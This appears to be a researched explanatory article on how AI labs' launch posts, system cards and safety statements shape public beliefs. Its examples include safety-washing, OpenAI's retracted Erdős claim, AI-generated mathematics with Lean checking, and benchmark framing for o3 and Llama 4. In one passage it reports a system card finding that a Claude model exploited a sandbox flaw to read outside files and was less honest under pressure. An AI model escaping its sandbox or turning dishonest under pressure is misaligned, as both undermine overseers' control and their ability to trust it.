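# How AI labs' promotional writing shapes what the public believes about AI safety and capability

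## What AI labs publish and why people worry about it

An AI lab is a company that trains large AI models and offers them to the public or to other businesses. The best known are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Meta (Llama). When a lab finishes a new model, the lab itself usually publishes the first account of what the model can do and how dangerous it might be. Journalists, investors and legislators start from that account because there is rarely another on the first day. Critics say that much of this writing is advertising and that it leaves readers with false beliefs about AI.

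### What a lab puts out

A lab usually first announces a model in a launch post, a web page with test scores and comparisons. Product and communications staff typically put it together from results that the researchers supply. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is a typical example. Near the top, two paragraphs before the prices, Anthropic credits the two models with helping engineers through software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, designing three working electronic devices from scratch, solving two open problems in the physics of black holes, and turning the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check, in 30 hours. A reader can't tell from this opening how many attempts were behind these successes, and three working devices from three attempts would be a different achievement from three out of forty.

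A feature post describes one result in detail. Anthropic promises that the features on its science blog, written by its own researchers or by guests, will have enough detail for a reader to follow both the science and the AI's part in it. In one of the first pieces, Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude through a calculation in theoretical physics. Posts like this give far more detail than a launch post, but about a case that somebody chose because it was interesting. Anthropic is franker than one might expect in the blog's introduction, where it warns that models can invent results and get stuck on problems an expert would find trivial.

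Labs publish most of the detail about a model in its system card, a technical document that research and safety staff release alongside the model. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, is 319 pages long. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, even Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these cards as they appear, skipped the parts that had changed little since earlier models. The cards include unflattering findings. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called the model "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models" and reported that an outside testing partner had seen it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, to read files outside.

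System cards also contain mistakes, and labs correct at least some of them publicly. In a correction dated June 25, Anthropic (2026) changed the alignment risk in the Fable 5 card's executive summary from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document, so the summary had overstated the lab's own estimate of the risk. In the same set of corrections, the company admitted that it had misdescribed how it graded one benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. Even in a long card, the risk judgments are the lab's own. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses one such judgment under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

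A safety statement is a public claim about how dangerous a model is or how the lab manages the danger. It can be a whole policy document or half a sentence. Anthropic opened its launch post for Claude Fable 5 by describing a model "that we've made safe for general use", then immediately said that its capabilities exceeded those of any model the company had made generally available. This safety came from filters that send queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

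Executives and researchers also post on social media under their own names. These posts contain the least detail, often just a sentence or two with a link or a screenshot, and readers may not be able to tell whether the author speaks for the company. Sometimes AI drafts the writing. In 2025 Slashdot carried a report on *Claude Explains*, an Anthropic blog that Claude drafted while the company kept hiring people for marketing, content and editorial work. Anthropic soon closed the blog.

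### Who the labs are writing for, and why outsiders rely on them

Customers are the obvious audience for what AI labs publish. On the day Fable 5 came out, a company representative told Fortune that Anthropic recommended people give the model their "most challenging work". Investors also read what labs publish, as do the researchers every lab is trying to hire. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do good using evidence and argument), raised the possibility that Anthropic had published claims about a model it was withholding in order to build excitement before selling shares to the public. Even if that was the motive, the claims could still be true. People also disagree about whether warnings of danger help sell a product, and there is separate evidence on that question.

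AI companies also write for regulators. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026), a study of how AI companies write about safety, quotes Anthropic asking that any regulation be "as surgical as possible" and Google advising governments to be cautious about changing liability law for AI. A company that wants light regulation has a reason to sound responsible, whether or not it is.

Some incentives discourage exaggeration. A business that buys access to a model because of a launch post will find out within days whether the model can do the work it needs, and a lab that disappoints its customers often enough will lose them. This check works best on claims that customers can test, and they cannot test some of the most important ones.

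When a lab withholds a model, only the partners it selects can test its claims about the model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, described Claude Mythos Preview as the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that its maker initially withheld from the public entirely. Testing can also be expensive. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a newsletter article, one coding benchmark cost $17.32 per task to run on Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, and $8.23 on the later Claude Opus 5. At the higher rate, each run of a 500-task test would cost about $8,660, and careful testers run a test more than once.

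Terms of use can also hinder testing. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Claude Opus 5*, citing a post by the organisers of ARC-AGI, gave this as the reason the model had no score on that benchmark, which includes puzzles the organisers keep secret. Other obstacles are hidden from testers. Anthropic disclosed in the Fable 5 card, in a passage a reader copied into another Hacker News thread, *System Card*, that it limits the model's effectiveness on requests to help build rival frontier models, and that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Someone testing the model on that kind of work would be measuring its limited performance, and would have to read the card to know it.

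### Three links in the worry

People who complain that labs mislead the public are making three claims that need separate evidence: a lab's statement goes beyond the evidence for it, the statement spreads further than its caveats, and readers end up with false beliefs.

An overclaim is a statement stronger than the evidence its author had at the time. A lab that announces a proof nobody has checked has overclaimed, even if the proof turns out to be right. If a lab reports a careful measurement, the report doesn't become an overclaim when a better measurement overturns it a year later. People often overclaim sincerely, so the term doesn't imply lying. Overclaims are common in reports of benchmark scores, because a score depends heavily on test conditions that the headline number leaves out.

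The launch of Fable 5 is a small example of how caveats get lost. Anthropic wrote that the model was state of the art on "nearly all tested benchmarks". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), published the same day, said it beat OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models "on all benchmarks, per Anthropic". This version lacks "nearly" and "tested", though Axios may have been working from a briefing or a comparison table that supported the stronger wording. Still, Anthropic's written claim was more careful than the one that reached news readers.

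Readers can form false beliefs even when no one has overclaimed or dropped a caveat. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported, citing Anthropic's early data, that Fable 5 answered everything itself in at least 95% of sessions, with no hand-over to the weaker model. It added that some users had complained in the past that the company's filters blocked too much. The filters concentrate on cybersecurity and biology, so the other sessions presumably came mostly from people who ask about those subjects. Mowshowitz found that a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions" triggered the hand-over, and Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a later update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that "substantially reduces false positives". Even if the 95% figure was exactly right, a biologist who took it as a forecast of their own experience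 could have been badly wrong.

Showing that a lab overstated a result is not enough to show that the public was fooled, though critics often treat the first as proof of the second. Someone may correct a flagrant overclaim within hours, before many people have seen it. A claim without any of its caveats may reach millions of readers who discount whatever companies say about themselves. The cases that follow test the links one by one.

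### Safety-washing

The safety version of this worry is called safetywashing. *Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the risks of advanced AI, modelled the word on greenwashing, which means making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. Its example was the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and many millions on television advertisements about it. A commenter recalled hearing the term among people working on AI ethics as early as 2018.

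Vaintrob (2023) discussed the idea more fully in *Beware safety-washing*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum that January. Vaintrob defines safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when it is not. A company might do this by choosing whichever approach to safety is convenient for it, or by setting up a safety team, publicizing it to the press and giving it little power. It might also talk about "safety" when it means only that its chatbot avoids offensive remarks. Vaintrob feared that people would then work for or fund companies they would otherwise avoid, and that a company that could easily get itself called safe would have less reason to do the difficult work of making its products safe.

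The best objection came from a commenter, who wrote that anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions or look at how it treats its animals, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The word could then be used to attack anyone who disagrees with the speaker about method. The commenter imagined a researcher who finds the arguments that AI could cause human extinction flimsy and works instead on nearer harms, such as sexist outputs or faulty medical diagnoses. That researcher could still face the charge despite making AI safer. Vaintrob agreed that the word could be misused this way, but doubted that the right approach to climate or humane farming is as settled as the commenter implied.

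The objection is strong against calling a company's whole research programme safety-washing, but much weaker against a charge about a particular statement. If a lab says it tested a model in a certain way before release, people who otherwise disagree about AI safety can still agree on whether it did.

### What researchers found in company language and video

Two studies from 2026 systematically examined how companies talk about AI. De and colleagues collected 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, finishing in July 2025. They searched each site for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 results per company, leaving out material they judged irrelevant to safety, such as marketing. The documents included 38 updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages.

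In these documents, the companies describe responsibility for safety as shared with users, governments and civil society. They are vague about who is accountable for harm that has already happened. They present safety as work that never ends, and compare it to radiation monitoring at nuclear plants and test flights of new aircraft. De and colleagues conclude that this language presents the companies as the natural stewards of AI and leaves them room to fail.

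De and colleagues use critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language builds and protects power. This method makes it hard to distinguish a tactic from an honest admission. Google wrote that leaving certain decisions about AI to companies alone "would be undemocratic". De and colleagues read this as a way for Google to keep its authority over all the ordinary cases, but another reader could take it as a plain concession. OpenAI's remark that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" gives the company an excuse in advance, but it is also true. The researchers call their readings situated and say the results do not generalise.

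In *Unveiling Hype Patterns in AI Advertising*, Zhu, Yao and Lupetti (2026) analysed 53 promotional YouTube videos from August 2022 to July 2024 for 29 generative AI products of interest to designers and other creative workers. They sorted the videos' sales techniques into six patterns, and most videos used more than one.

| Pattern | Videos, of 53 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Mystify AI | 50 | Hiding how the product works, inflating its performance, leaving out risks, talk of "magic" |
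| Democratise AI | 23 | Promising that anyone can now do skilled work |
| Prophesy AI | 16 | Announcing a new era, or selling unfinished features as breakthroughs |
| Anthropomorphise AI | 15 | Presenting the product as a partner, companion or muse |
| AI washing | 11 | Borrowing the prestige of ChatGPT, or offering AI as the cure for everything |
| Fearmongering | 8 | Suggesting that people who do not adopt the product will fall behind |

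One advertiser promised to make users "10x more efficient". Others put "Screens simulated" in tiny type beneath a bold slogan. Only four videos labeled their footage as unmodified output, and only eight made any claim about safety or compliance.

Zhu and colleagues reached the figure of 50 out of 53 partly by counting the omission of risks and compliance information as a form of mystification. Most of the videos omitted this information, so most qualify even if nothing in them was untrue. The researchers also found good practice, often in the same videos. Seventeen disclosed technical details, for instance by showing the product in use or explaining how it works. The sample mixes large technology firms with start-ups, so it describes the advertising of AI products in general better than it describes advertising by the handful of labs that build the most capable models.

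Neither team compared what the companies said with what the products could do, or asked readers or viewers what they had come to believe. De and colleagues list surveys and controlled experiments on audiences as future work.

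## OpenAI's claim to have solved ten Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand conjectures, some of them curiosities and some central to number theory. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, runs a website that lists them and marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025, a vice president of OpenAI announced that GPT-5, then the company's newest model, had solved ten of the open ones. GPT-5 had only found solutions that other people had already published.

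### How the claim grew

Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, traces the episode to an idle evening when Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's list. Problem 339 looked too easy to still be open, and Sawhney had often found, after enough googling, that somebody had already solved such problems. This time Sawhney asked ChatGPT, which pointed to a reference. Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently taken leave from academia to work for OpenAI, and they used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

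Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, described the first find on X around October 11. In the post, quoted in eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), Bubeck called GPT-5 "superhuman at literature search" and wrote that it had "solved" problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". Bubeck put the first "solved" in quotation marks, and readers of the post were unlikely to mistake the find for new mathematics.

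Sellke then reported a larger set of results, with solutions to ten problems that were "listed as open" and partial progress on eleven more. This was also true but easier to misread, because a reader had to notice the word "listed" and know what it meant on this site. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, repeated the news without that word. "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", Weil wrote, adding that they had all been open for decades. This was false, because the problems had already been solved even though the website listed them as open.

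On Bloom's site, "open" means that Bloom has not seen a paper that solves the problem, whereas mathematicians ordinarily use the word for a problem that nobody has solved. Erdős's problems are often open only in Bloom's sense, because he can't read everything and many of the problems are obscure enough that a solution goes unnoticed. The paper containing the solution may never mention Erdős. Howlett gives the example of problem 1089, which somebody had unknowingly solved in an offhand remark deep in a 1981 paper. Google's Gemini model found the remark.

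Bubeck posted again on Friday, October 17, this time using the phrase that caused the trouble, that GPT-5 had "found" solutions. About 100,000 people viewed the post, according to Marcus, in *Erdosgate*. (Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of AI companies.)

### The correction

Bloom replied on X that the claim was "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained, "GPT-5 found references, which solved these problems, that I personally was unaware of." The Decoder, a news site whose report other outlets picked up, misquoted the phrase as "a dramatic misinterpretation", which shifts some of the blame from the writer to the reader.

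According to Marcus, the pushback began within hours of Bubeck's Friday post. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Bubeck deleted the post the next day, and Weil's disappeared too. In a longer post some days later, Bubeck regretted causing "a lot of unnecessary confusion". He also said that the October 11 remark about problem 339 had been tongue-in-cheek, although the October 11 post, unlike Friday's, was accurate.

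Marcus didn't know anybody who believed Bubeck's explanation. The October 11 post counts in Bubeck's favor, because someone planning to pass off a literature search as a discovery would be unlikely to announce the search first. But it also means, as The Decoder pointed out, that Bubeck knew what GPT-5 had contributed and chose an ambiguous phrase anyway. Weil may have misread Sellke, but Weil's post was still an overclaim, because Weil had no evidence that the problems were unsolved and could have asked a colleague.

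A hundred thousand views is not a huge audience for a claim about AI, and most of the news coverage came after Bloom's correction and was about the embarrassment. Landymore's Futurism story, *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete "Embarrassing" Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*, carried the subtitle "AI hype at its finest". So anyone who heard about the ten problems from the press probably learned at the same time that the claim was false. The people most likely to have been misled were those who saw the posts on X in the first hours and never came back to the subject.

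Some of the coverage overcorrected. In a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But for problem 339, at least, ChatGPT had told Sawhney that there was a reference, and people at OpenAI later left that out.

### Four months later

By February 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 of the site's 1,179 problems into the "solved" column, according to a page that the mathematician Terence Tao had started. Howlett reports that most of this work was still literature search, but that in many other cases models had combined known theorems into new or better solutions, often in dialogue with a mathematician. In at least two cases, a model had produced an original, valid proof for a previously unsolved problem with little human input, which would have supported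 a claim of two solutions rather than the ten Weil claimed.

That month a group of eleven mathematicians ran a more demanding test called First Proof. They chose ten results they had proved but not published, and gave anyone with an AI model about a week to prove them. They had tried the questions on models beforehand to check that no answers were already in circulation, but missed a partial proof on an old version of Martin Hairer's website. Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, had contributed the problem without remembering that proof, which suggests that existing solutions are easy to overlook, even for the person who wrote them.

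Many of the submitted proofs were bad. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto reviewed the ones in circulation and thought most were bogus, though a few might be correct. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, complained that a model will produce a confident solution about 90% of the time, whether or not it has one. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* said the immediate lesson was that AI was not about to replace mathematicians, and Howlett wrote that AI was nowhere near solving major open problems.

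That second judgment lasted about three months, until an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May. The conjecture is a famous one about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

### Out of how many?

In August, OpenAI announced ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which also mentioned the May result. The company said that it had spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noticed that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without getting a result. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passed on a rumor that the company had tried about 500 problems, which would make the success rate 2%. This was only a rumor, but OpenAI had left room for it by publishing its successes without the number of attempts.

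In September, 10,000 AI agents working under OpenAI's mathematicians settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they showed the equations can sometimes "blow up".

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* introduced them as "a broad range of new mathematical results" and used none of the exclamation marks of the year before. This time OpenAI also said how many problems it had given the model, about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reported that most of the results came from a single prompt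 to a single agent.

Two outside groups examined the numbers in the first week. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) broke down OpenAI's claim about each problem, and Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) followed the corrections. The main rates are as follows.

| What is counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a solution or some progress | 372 of about 4,000 tried | 9% |
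| Problems that OpenAI said it had solved completely | about 234 of about 4,000 tried | 6% |
| Manuscripts withdrawn the next day | 3 of 722 | 0.4% |
| Manuscripts withdrawn or revised the next day | 17 of 722 | 2.4% |

A mathematician who reads that a model has solved 372 open problems may expect it to solve the next one too, but at a 9% success rate it would fail about ten times out of eleven. Still, specialists had failed to solve these problems, often for decades, so solving 9% of them with a few hours of computing on each is astonishing. Leech and colleagues call it "insanely impressive", while noting that OpenAI had given a rate of 45% with an earlier announcement. Including the 2% from the August rumor, three success rates appeared in about two months. They can't be used to rank the models, because the rate depends on which problems somebody chose to try.

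The 0.4% is a minimum, because it counts only the errors found in about a day, and specialists would need months to read the papers. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that more errors would probably surface. One wrong sign led to all three withdrawals, because it invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Other papers in the release also depend on each other. Leech and colleagues point out that the version for fractions of the proof concerning Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has solutions, relies on two other new papers in the release. The 14 revisions are less alarming than they may look, since they included clearer wording and a corrected citation, and Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics.

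### What a proof checker can tell an outsider

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. An author writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows logically. A wrong sign would normally stop a proof from passing, and none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. Anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the check, so readers don't have to trust OpenAI or its model about the reasoning. That makes a Lean check close to an independent evaluation, a test that is designed, run and published by people outside the lab's control.

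The weak point of a computer-checked proof is the statement of the theorem, which a person still has to read. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, illustrates this with a few lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem: if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will accept it as well-formed, but would reject any attempt to prove it. It is more dangerous to write a statement that is easier to prove than the real theorem, because Lean will then accept a correct proof of the wrong thing.

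Such a slip is much easier to catch in some proofs than in others. One of the October papers concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter have real part 1/2, and the paper proves that none has a real part above 7/8. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging. By contrast, the company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry, and the essential definitions alone run to about 5,600 lines. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

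The OpenAI papers also have a cruder problem. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. Paper 194 claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. Xena calls this an impressive result in itself and adds that OpenAI never said the code covered more. By this count, about 250 main theorems do have a formal proof. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), summarizing a report in The Verge, gives OpenAI's own number as 300, though the two counts may not cover quite the same thing. A reader who has only heard that "the proof is checked in Lean" can't tell whether a given paper is one of the 38.

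An independent reviewer may also lack the hardware to run the check. When Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Xena's author to look at the 13 million lines of code. The author's own machine ran out of memory, and he or she refused to vouch for anything until Anthropic lent a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Lean itself can have bugs, and AI is very good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), refers to two investigations of such bugs in August alone. The remedy is to run the same proof through several kernels written by different people, on the theory that they won't all share a mistake. Lean now comes with four extra kernels, including con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under the supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner,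 2026) recounts that when Anthropic models proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, outsiders used con-leche to check the proof. So people were checking an Anthropic proof with a tool that an Anthropic model had helped build. This overlap is less of a concern because the official kernel had checked the proof of con-leche's consistency and anyone could run the other kernels too. Breitner had also never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

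A proof checker cannot show whether a result is new. If OpenAI had written all ten of the 2025 solutions in Lean, they would presumably have passed, since they were correct, but Weil's claim would still have been false. Bloom exposed the error because he knew what the list meant. Lean also cannot show how often a model failed or what prompts people used to get the result, and OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs.

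### How mathematicians and the press judged the release

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, called October 6 one of the biggest days in the history of mathematics in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). He is married to Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. One of the 722 manuscripts proves the conjecture and includes Lean code. On the first night, Moshkovitz found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", and found that it invents a completely new and bizarre kind of code. Aaronson's impression at that point was that almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by a human.

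The mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts gathered signed responses over the next few days. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens says that the 7/8 result had seemed like complete science fiction. Roman Sauer was stunned to recognize a favorite trick from an earlier paper in the solutions to two very different problems. Xiaolei Wu found almost every major open problem in group theory on the list, and noticed that some colleagues still insisted the problems solved in their own fields hadn't been very important.

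Henry Wilton thought that a company wanting to destroy the mathematical community could hardly have chosen a better method. He objected that OpenAI named no authors, bypassed the journals, and had not disclosed how it selected problems or how often it failed. Marcus similarly wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that the company's account of its procedure would never pass peer review and that "we know nothing about the failure rate". Wilton and Marcus may not have seen the figure of 4,000 when they wrote, which answers part of their criticism but doesn't show how OpenAI selected the problems.

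Few of the critics thought the mathematics was fake. A group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release because mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson compared this objection to G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had wanted all those new identities. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard et al., 2026), by seven specialists in computer-checked proof, describes their colleagues' reactions as ranging from excitement to frustration. The seven were worried about the rush to formalize everything, but did not doubt that AI had become remarkably good at proving theorems.

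The press mostly reported that mathematicians were shocked. *OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs roil the field* (Gonzalez, 2026), published by the news site Semafor, used "breakthroughs" in its headline without the quotation marks that Bloomberg had put around the word a year earlier. According to Signal Desk's summary, The Verge spoke to more than three dozen mathematicians, who used words like "overwhelming" and "surreal", and it discussed at length who would have to do the checking. OpenAI's post on X, whose claim mostly held up, reached 15.2 million views, about 150 times the figure Marcus gave for Bubeck's post, whose claim was false.

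### The opposite mistake

Olson's 2025 column took the Erdős blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to super-intelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". The blunder was good evidence that people at the company wrote carelessly about their results, but poor evidence of what their models would soon be able to do. The first original AI proofs of Erdős problems came about four months after the blunder, and the Navier–Stokes result came within a year of it. A reader who believed Weil would have been wrong about all ten problems but, by luck, better prepared for 2026 than one who dismissed AI mathematics because of the blunder.

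Tao did better than either by describing what the tools could do at the time. In October 2025, according to The Decoder, he thought the most immediate use of AI in mathematics was to speed up tedious jobs such as literature search, and what happened on Bloom's site over the next four months confirmed this. Forecasting was much harder, even for people who followed the subject closely. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a dinner on November 19, 2026, at which somebody asked whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away. Aaronson said not to be sure of such things anymore, and woke up the next morning to the news of a proof in 17.4 million lines of Lean.

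## Benchmark scores in the launches of o3 and Llama 4

The benchmark scores that labs report in launch posts are usually correct. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who works on testing models, thinks that outright fraud is rare and that labs' specific statements about their scores are almost always true. But Chan's July 2024 essay *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* explains that a correct score can still mislead readers about which model is better.

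### Four ways to mislead with a true score

Chan gave four reasons, one of which is that a lab chooses which benchmarks to report and how to run them. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step before answering, which usually raises a score, but all the rival models' scores came from runs without such prompting. Under the same conditions as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which reduced its lead over Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, at 86.8%, from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI's caption disclosed the step-by-step prompting but not that the other models were tested without it. OpenAI also reported only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3, and Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Opus on the others.

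Another reason is that a name like "GPT-4" covers a series of models that the company keeps updating. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, but OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks both were tested on. Chan didn't consider this dishonest, because even researchers struggle to keep track of rival labs' model versions. From using the models, Chan still thought Opus was slightly better.

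A headline score can also hide important differences. Google's PaLM scored 69.6% on MMLU and OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored 65%, but code-davinci-002 was much better at coding and mathematics, and most people came to find it more useful. In Chan's other example, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon, and divided the work into five stages. It treated the stages as separate experiments, applied a statistical correction that made the threshold for significance five times as strict, and reported no significant effect. Chan argued that the stages were parts of one task, and that adding them together gave a significant effect for people with some expertise. If Chan is right, OpenAI's summary made the model look safer than the data did.

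Finally, benchmarks rarely measure what people want from a model. Few customers need one that answers multiple-choice questions about history. Chan thought that a difference of less than one point between two good models probably meant very little, but was willing to take large gaps as real evidence.

### o3 and FrontierMath

Five months after the essay, OpenAI announced a very large gap. On December 20, 2024, it previewed a model called o3 and reported its score on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours to solve, and sometimes days. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said on a livestream that everything else on the market scored less than 2%, whereas o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings" could get over 25%. (Test-time compute is the computing power a model spends on answering, for instance by thinking for longer or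 making several attempts.)

OpenAI released o3 to the public the following April. Epoch AI, the research institute that built FrontierMath, tested the released model and reported on April 18 that it scored about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

The two figures are compatible. Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* pointed out that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matched Epoch's, but Chen had quoted the higher one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says the gap may be because OpenAI used more computing power, better software around the model, or an earlier set of 180 problems where Epoch used 290. Epoch had no part in OpenAI's runs and couldn't say which of these mattered most.

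The model had also changed. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on visual puzzles, examined the December preview at OpenAI's invitation and the public version in April. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences that OpenAI confirmed. The public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and able to handle images, and customers could not buy as much computing per question as the preview had used. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the public model on it directly.

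| | o3 as previewed, December 2024 | o3 as released, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 25.2% and a lower score of 10% or less (OpenAI) | About 10% (Epoch AI) |
| ARC-AGI-1, low computing setting | 76% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-1, highest setting with a usable result | 88% | 53% |

Chen's statement was probably accurate and included the main condition, but the comparison was less fair. The 2% figure for other models presumably came from ordinary runs, so Chen was comparing o3 using a large amount of computing power with rivals that lacked it, much as OpenAI had done with step-by-step prompting on MMLU. Comparing roughly 10% with 2% would have been fairer and would still have shown a remarkable improvement.

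In April, Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said on a livestream that the company had optimized the released o3 for speed and real-world use, and that its benchmark results might differ from the preview's. But people who remembered only the "25%" from December could not get that performance. In a comment under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an Epoch employee wrote that the smaller o3-mini had come with a similar pair of scores, and that Epoch was "pretty sure" the public could not reach the higher one.

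### Who paid for the test

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath. This was not public until the day of the o3 announcement, about six weeks after Epoch introduced the benchmark. Epoch did not explain until January what OpenAI had received in return.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalizing. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor. Epoch asked for permission before the benchmark's launch in November but didn't get it until the run-up to the o3 announcement. Epoch accepted some of the blame because many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and the contract had never prevented Epoch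 from telling them.

OpenAI could have the solutions to benchmark problems without training on them. To check, one can compare a model's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its results on held-out problems, whose solutions OpenAI lacks. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports this comparison for a later OpenAI model. On the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems open to OpenAI and 42% of the held-out ones, which looks a little suspicious. On the hardest problems, it did better on the held-out ones, solving 55% of them and 25% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is decent evidence that OpenAI wasn't cheating with GPT-5.4, though the held-out sets are small enough that a modest advantage could go unnoticed. It can't settle what happened with o3 in December 2024, when the held-out set wasn't finished.

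### Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena

Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 was worse, because Meta had both versions of the model on the same day and advertised one with the other's score.

The score came from the Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The Arena turns millions of votes into a rating for each model, using a statistical method that also works for chess players and sports teams. On the usual scale, model A beats model B with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), where A and B are their ratings. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. An 11-point lead makes very little difference, raising the chance of winning from 50% to just under 52%.

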